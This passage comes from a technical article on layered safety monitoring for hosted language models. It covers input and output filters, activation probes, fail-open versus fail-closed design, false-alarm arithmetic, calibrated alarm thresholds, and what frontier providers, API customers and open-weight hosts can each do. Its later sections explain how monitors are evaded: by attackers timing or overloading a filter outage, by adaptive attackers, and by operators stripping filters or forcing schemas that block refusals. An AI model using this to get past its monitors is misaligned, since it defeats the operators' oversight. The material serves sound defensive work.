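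Most of these requests contained no prompt for a text filter to check. When visitors did send prompts, they often wanted to find out which model was really answering. The most common test was a sheep riddle with different numbers each time, so a near-duplicate counter would catch the repeats but an exact-match counter would miss them. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times. Other visitors tried to replace a server's model, which could let them alter instructions sent to a user's tools.

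Lenhard's company, Vectoral, sells fraud detection and built the decoys to collect data for it, so it benefits when the threat looks large. According to the post, scanners find an exposed server "within minutes", but the first malicious request took up to five hours. However, the finding that jailbreaks were rare does little to help sales. The numbers come from servers that looked open to anyone, so they are weak evidence about attacks on services that require an account. An address can also be shared by many people or belong to one person's rented machine.

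### When honest users look like attackers

Safety evaluators deliberately produce most of the suspicious patterns. Larsen's experiment on unstable refusals needed 17,520 requests per model. On a hosted service, it would look like repeated sampling and a sweep over settings, with a very high refusal rate. A company's nightly software tests also repeat the same prompts, and hundreds of accounts in a large office can share one IP address.

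Even an accurate monitor will flag many honest accounts when attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 attackers and 999 honest accounts. Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for its extraction classifiers. An operator with similarly accurate classifiers should still look for a second kind of evidence before banning anyone.

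Besides the prompts themselves, the best evidence is often a sign of concealment. An evaluator may send thousands of prompts that the model refuses, but usually does so from one account in their own name. Hundreds of accounts with false identities and disposable email addresses are much less likely to have an innocent explanation.

The operator can also choose a milder response while it investigates, such as a lower rate limit. The US agencies suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers, which seems a poor choice when the suspicion may be wrong. A customer would receive worse answers without knowing why, and an evaluator might publish false results about the model. If the operator openly refused their requests instead, they could appeal.

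Anthropic and OpenAI both accept appeals against bans through online forms. Anthropic can also require suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and it bans those that don't. Verification can let a wrongly flagged user keep access, but it reduces their privacy and excludes people who lack accepted documents. An appeal works better if the operator states which rule the account broke and has someone other than the original investigator review it. The operator can name the rule without revealing its exact thresholds.

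Verified access programs check who users are before an alarm occurs. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But attackers also pose as the people such programs are meant to help. Anthropic had to strengthen verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most often.

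Approval can come with conditions. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asks every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. The operator of a public service could raise a tester's limits on refusals and near-duplicate prompts but keep the alerts for new addresses and resale, so that anyone who stole the tester's key would still trigger an alarm.

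## How are the layers combined, and what do they cost?

A server with several monitors can run fast checks on every request and slower ones only on the few that still look doubtful. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens to traffic when a monitor breaks. The table describes one design for a public service that runs its own model. The times are rough targets, and the last column reflects a judgment about which mistake would be worse.

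| Layer | What it can decide | Time available | If the layer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings check at the gateway | Reject the request or limit a setting | A few milliseconds | Block |
| Input text filter and schema audit | Refuse, use a weaker model, or request a closer check | About 300 milliseconds | Use a weaker model |
| Configuration check at start-up | Keep the server out of service | Minutes | Block |
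| Configuration check while running | Take the server out of service | About a minute per round | Let traffic through for a few rounds, then block |
| Activation probe | Stop the reply or request a closer check | One token, often 10 to 50 milliseconds | Send every reply to the slower output filter |
| Output text filter | Withhold text or end the reply | Up to a second per piece of text | Hold the text, then block |
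| Request log | Nothing by itself | No limit | Store records locally; block when storage is full |
| Analysis across accounts | Lower limits, revoke keys, ban accounts | Minutes to days | Let traffic through, but keep existing limits and bans |

The input filter can run while the model processes the prompt. In the SGLang tests of the Iris probe, the first token typically took 288 milliseconds without a probe, so a filter that finished by then would have added no delay. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model for cybersecurity work, reports a first-stage filter that screens each request in 8 milliseconds.

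A monitor can route a flagged request to another model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Claude's apps rerun many flagged requests on a less capable model and show the user a notice. This makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning don't get this fallback, and companies that use the API have to set it up themselves.

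Telling users about a safeguard matters too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic initially restricted Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models without telling the affected users. Anthropic later apologized and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. On a service with 10 million daily requests, that would be 3,000 requests a day affected without explanation.

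### When a monitor breaks

*Countermind* (2025), a proposed security architecture for language models, distinguishes three ways to handle a broken component. A fail-closed system rejects requests it can't check, and a fail-open system lets them through. A "degraded-safe" system keeps a reduced service running when a less critical component fails. Using a weaker model while the input filter is down is a compromise of this kind.

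Existing products handle filter failures differently. Microsoft's content filter for Azure OpenAI fails open, meaning that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes and returns a success code. The only sign of the failure is an error message in the filter results, so a developer's program has to check for it and withhold the reply if it appears.

Defaults can differ even between plug-ins for the same gateway. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* describes a plug-in that waits up to 10 seconds for an outside checking service and blocks the request if the service is unavailable. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* describes one that waits up to 30 seconds and lets the request through if the service is unavailable. A company that switched from the first to the second and kept the defaults would let unchecked requests through during outages.

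Suppose a fail-open filter is down 0.1% of the time on a service with 10 million daily requests, 100 of them malicious. About 10,000 requests a day would go unchecked, including, on average, one malicious request every ten days. This assumes malicious requests arrive at random. An attacker who can tell when the filter is down, or can overload it, would get far more through.

Each layer that blocks traffic when it fails adds downtime. If five such layers each fail independently 0.1% of the time, the service is down for about 3.6 hours a month, compared with 43 minutes for one layer. Programs that automatically resend failed requests can prolong an outage. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a brief fault at a model provider caused 100 programs to retry at the same fixed intervals. Their combined retries kept exceeding the provider's rate limit, and 25% of requests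 failed permanently. Adding a random delay before each retry spreads out the load.

Some faults produce no error. In another of Pandey and Singh's tests, two processes handled the same conversation at once, and the second overwrote a message that the first had saved. Every request returned a success code, although part of the history had disappeared. A monitor that reads the saved history would check a different conversation from the one that took place. Pandey and Singh consider silent faults the most serious kind, but their catalog has only five entries, two of them silent, which is too few to show how common such faults are.

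A monitor can also work correctly but not cover every route. For example, some gateways check chat messages but not uploaded files. The regular test requests used to check the log can expose both problems if they also contain a harmless item that every monitor should flag and the operator sends them through every route.

### One request through the design

In a hypothetical example, a two-year-old business account sends an ordinary-sounding prompt to complete a training record. The request is for 16 replies at a temperature of 1.0, although the account has always requested one reply at 0.2. It also includes a 40,000-character schema, about 20 times as long as any the account has sent before. All of these values are within the service's limits.

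The operator can combine the signals by multiplying the odds of malice by a factor for each one, as it does to link accounts. If 20% of malicious requests and 1% of harmless ones have settings that are new for the account, then finding new settings multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 20. These figures and the other factors below are invented.

| Layer | What it records | Result | Effect on the odds |
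|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Requested and effective settings, key, network address | Allowed, but new for this account | × 20 |
| Input filter | Score of 0.02, filter version | Looks harmless | × 0.5 |
| Schema audit | Hash, length, joint score of 0.35 with the prompt | Much dictated text; below the threshold of 0.8 | × 40 |
| Configuration check | Hash of the approved manifest | Server matches | × 1 |
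| Probe | Highest score of 0.6, reply and token number | Below the threshold of 0.7 | × 50 |
| Output filter | Score of 0.45 for text taken from the JSON fields | Below the threshold of 0.8 | × 10 |

If 100 of 10 million requests are malicious, the odds that a given request is malicious start at about 1 to 100,000. The checks before generation raise the odds 400-fold, to 1 to 250. These odds are too low to justify a refusal but high enough for the server to buffer the reply instead of streaming it. The probe raises the odds to 1 to 5, so the server pauses the reply and sends it to the slower output filter. The filter raises the odds to 2 to 1, and the server withholds the reply, although no score reached its own threshold.

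Here too, the signals may not be independent. If the company has just installed a new program, its settings and schemas would change together. The two signals might then multiply the odds by only 50 instead of 800, which would lower the final odds to 1 to 8. In that case, switching to a weaker model would be better than refusing.

Slower analysis can help explain the request. If the log shows a new network address and the same schema hash in several recently created accounts, someone has probably stolen the key, and the operator should revoke it and contact the customer. If the address is familiar and the company confirms that it now produces safety training, the operator can approve the schema and settings.

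In practice, the factors are hard to estimate because an operator knows of few confirmed attacks. It can use requests from hired testers instead, but real attackers may behave differently. A small statistical model trained on all the scores would at least account for signals that tend to occur together.

### False alarms among 10 million requests

Malicious requests are rarer here than attackers' accounts were in the earlier example, so false alarms outnumber detections by a much wider margin. Suppose the first stage detects 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. An independent second stage checks only the flagged requests. It detects 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

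| Point in the process | Malicious requests | Harmless requests | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

If each alert takes five minutes to review, a day's alerts from the first stage would occupy about 105 full-time reviewers, and those left after the second stage would occupy two. However, the second stage misses nine attacks that the first one caught, and it can't catch the ten that the first stage missed.

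Published results can hide this problem because test sets contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic. The two-stage system in *CT0* detected 94.4% of harmful requests on a jailbreak benchmark, and 98.4% of the requests it flagged were harmful. But only about 210 of the 2,210 test requests were harmless, and the system flagged 14.8% of those. At the same rates, a service with 10 million daily requests, about 100 of them harmful, would detect 94 harmful requests and get about 1.5 million false alarms. Ordinary requests are probably easier to classify than the benchmark's harmless ones, so the real number of false alarms should be much lower, but the 98.4% figure is almost no help in estimating it.

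### When both stages make the same mistakes

The calculation above assumes that if the first stage wrongly flags a harmless request, the second stage is no more likely to flag it than any other harmless request. That is optimistic, because some harmless requests, such as a question about how a virus spreads, may resemble dangerous ones to both stages.

If the stages have false-alarm rates of *a* and *b* and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of harmless requests that both flag is

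$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

With false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%, a correlation of 0.1 between the two stages' false alarms raises the number of false alarms from 100 to about 3,200 a day. If detection stays the same, the malicious share of the final alerts falls from 45% to about 2.4%. A developer should measure the second stage's false-alarm rate on requests that the first stage has flagged, because an average over all traffic would hide the overlap.

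Shared errors also weaken filters that run side by side, where any one of them can block a request. In tests by Luo and Han, three output filters cut attack success by 67%, 71% and 67% when each was used alone. If their misses were independent, all three together would leave only about 3% of the original attack success. They left 13%, and adding a fourth filter lowered this by less than one percentage point. The figures are averages over several attacks, so the comparison is rough, but some attacks evidently get past all of these filters.

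Monitors that use different information, such as Anthropic's probe and text classifier, should share fewer errors. A check of settings or account history should differ even more from a text filter, because neither depends on the wording.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Someone still has to choose the score at which a monitor raises an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a way to choose it that limits the false-alarm rate. Another model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the output is safe each time the output grows. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score *s* falls below a threshold λ:

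$$\text{alarm at the first } t \text{ with } s_t < \lambda$$

To set λ, the operator runs the monitor on a calibration set of safe conversations and counts the false alarms at each possible threshold. A higher threshold catches more harm but produces more false alarms. If *k* of *n* safe conversations cause an alarm and the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of ε, the method picks the highest threshold for which

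$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

With 999 safe conversations and a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate, the threshold may cause at most nine false alarms. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a rate above 1%. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen probability. At 95% confidence, the bound the researchers use would allow only three false alarms in the same 999 conversations.

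The operator can instead limit missed detections by calibrating on unsafe conversations. The method doesn't limit missed detections and false alarms at once, because moving its single threshold to reduce one increases the other.

#### Comparison with a more complex monitor

Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with two forms of an existing method, e-valuator. E-valuator learns what the verifier's scores usually look like at each step of safe and unsafe outputs, and raises an alarm when the scores so far fit the unsafe pattern much better than the safe one. All four monitors received the same scores and calibration data.

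Three experiments compared the simple threshold with e-valuator, one on wrong answers to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Mistral model, and two on harmful conversations. The simple threshold kept false alarms within the chosen limit in all three. One form of e-valuator exceeded the limit on the Mistral model when it was set at 5% and at 10%. E-valuator sometimes detected more unsafe outputs, but the simple threshold raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through the wrong mathematical solutions it caught. Early alarms are more useful when the service streams its replies.

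The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of method. On FineHarm, a set of single exchanges, the simple monitors detected nearly all harmful replies with the help of a verifier trained on that data to judge individual tokens. On longer conversations from Anthropic's testers, with Llama Guard as the verifier, detection stayed below 80%.

The researchers also tried replacing the verifier with the model's own log probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to collect. At a false-alarm limit near 30%, this monitor detected about half of the wrong mathematical answers, compared with over 90% for the verifier. Log probabilities are therefore a poor substitute for a trained monitor, at least for detecting mathematical mistakes.

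That limit is also far too loose for a public service. Even a 5% limit would allow 500,000 false alarms a day on 10 million requests. Reaching 0.1% requires at least 999 safe examples, and with only 999, the threshold must flag none of them.

#### When the guarantee stops holding

The guarantee requires calibration data that resemble the traffic the monitor later receives. Adaptive attackers mainly undermine a limit on missed detections, because they look for harmful text that the verifier scores as safe. A threshold that missed 5% of last month's attacks may miss most of the new ones. The limit on false alarms can still hold, since it depends only on safe conversations.

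A change in decoding settings can break both limits. If the operator calibrates the monitor at a temperature of 0.7 and then lets callers choose 1.5, harmless replies become more unusual and the verifier may start to flag them. Schemas could have a similar effect, because short JSON fields look unlike the prose in most calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers or changed settings, so the size of these effects is unknown.

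An average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If the rate is 1% for 95% of requests and 8% for the 5% with schemas, the overall rate is only 1.35%. The operator can calibrate separately for common combinations of settings if it has enough examples of each. It can also send callers with rare combinations to a slower monitor, and recalibrate after every change to the model or its permitted settings.

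The same procedure could set the threshold for a combined score, such as the odds in the invented request. The false-alarm limit would then hold even if the factors were poor guesses, as long as the traffic stayed similar. With poor guesses, though, the system would detect fewer attacks.

### Delay, computing and wrong refusals

The delay depends heavily on which filters the operator combines. Luo and Han measured it while protecting Llama 3 8B on one H100 GPU:

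| Combination | Average reduction in attack success | Added delay | Size of the filters, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters | 87% | None measurable | 7 billion |
| Two input and two output filters | 95% | 0.48 seconds | 35 billion |
| Two input filters, an added safety reminder and three output filters | 97% | 2.16 seconds | 43 billion |

The last combination adds more than a second and a half to gain about three percentage points over the middle one. The larger sets of filters also need several times as much memory as the small model they protect, though they would add relatively little to the memory needed for a model with a trillion parameters.

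In a staged design, most of the cost can come from the cheap stage because it processes everything. One of Anthropic's earlier systems used a small text classifier that cost about a third as much per exchange as the larger one behind it. About 10% of traffic reached the larger one. The small classifier's share of the cost was therefore

$$\frac{0.33}{0.33 + 0.10} \approx 77\%$$

as Cunningham and colleagues report. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that cost .

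A badly placed threshold can cancel the time saved by running the slowest stage on only some texts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a pipeline that sends a text to its slowest stage when the score is close to the threshold. For toxic language, the threshold was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 on either side covered scores from 0 to 0.30. Most texts went to the slowest stage, presumably because harmless text usually scores close to zero. Average latency was 75 milliseconds, compared with 59 milliseconds when the margin was 0.05.

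Refusing harmless requests can be a bigger drawback than the expense of computing. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and did not want to delay the release by weeks or months. As a result, people who asked about symptoms or laboratory results often got an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an updated classifier reduced these biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin, and professional work in areas such as virology and drug design still goes to another model.

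Anthropic charges for requests that its most accurate classifiers, which cover biology, distillation and frontier-model development, block. Customers also pay when one of these classifiers blocks a harmless request.

### What different operators can do

A company that trains and serves its own model can run every layer, while its customers have fewer options.

| Layer | Frontier provider | Company renting a hosted model | Someone running open weights |
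|---|---|---|---|
| Settings checks | Yes | Yes, for its own users | Yes |
| Configuration checks | Yes | Its own prompts and gateway only | Yes |
| Activation probes | Yes | No | Yes, with enough expertise |
| Text filters | Yes | Yes, in addition to the provider's | Yes |
| Logs and account analysis | All customers, within contract limits | Its own users | Its own users, if any |
| Who can remove the layers | The provider | Each company can remove its own | The operator can remove all of them |

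#### Frontier providers

A frontier provider can also monitor its own use of a model. OpenAI says it monitors complete records of GPT-6 Astra's work in internal development and deployment, including the model's written reasoning. The model must also pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

The main limit on monitoring is access to customers' data. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let customers keep logs in their own cloud under their own encryption keys while Anthropic runs the detection. Anthropic's employees do not review the conversations, according to Help Net Security (*Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). The Stack reports that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, and that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier. This arrangement suits banks and law firms with confidential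 records. But if the customer's own staff review the alerts, it protects less well against misuse that their management approves.

#### Companies that rent a model

A company that uses a model through an API can't install a probe, because it doesn't receive the activations. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, therefore treats suitability for remote models as one of the main ways to classify guardrails. The company can still restrict its users' settings, run text filters and keep its own logs. It also knows what its application is for, which gives it an advantage over the provider. If its own developers write all the schemas, its gateway can accept only those, so the company doesn't need to audit schemas from strangers.

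The company also depends on the provider's monitors, which can differ between platforms. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own services on August 6, 2026, and said the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms would follow. Until they did, the same question could be handled differently depending on where the company rented the model. The company should test the provider's safeguards on the platform it uses and check what happens when they fail.

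#### People who run open weights

Someone who hosts an open-weight model can run nearly every check that a frontier provider can, though usually with fewer staff. A small organization could begin by blocking the engine's administrative endpoints to protect against outsiders, comparing the chat template with the developer's original to detect a tampered download, and adding two lightweight input filters to limit misuse by its own users.

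These layers protect the organization that runs the server, but they don't protect anyone else from that organization. An operator who wants harmful output can remove the filters and probes, permit any decoding setting, impose a schema that rules out refusals and delete the logs. The model's training may still make it refuse, but an operator who has the weights can change them.
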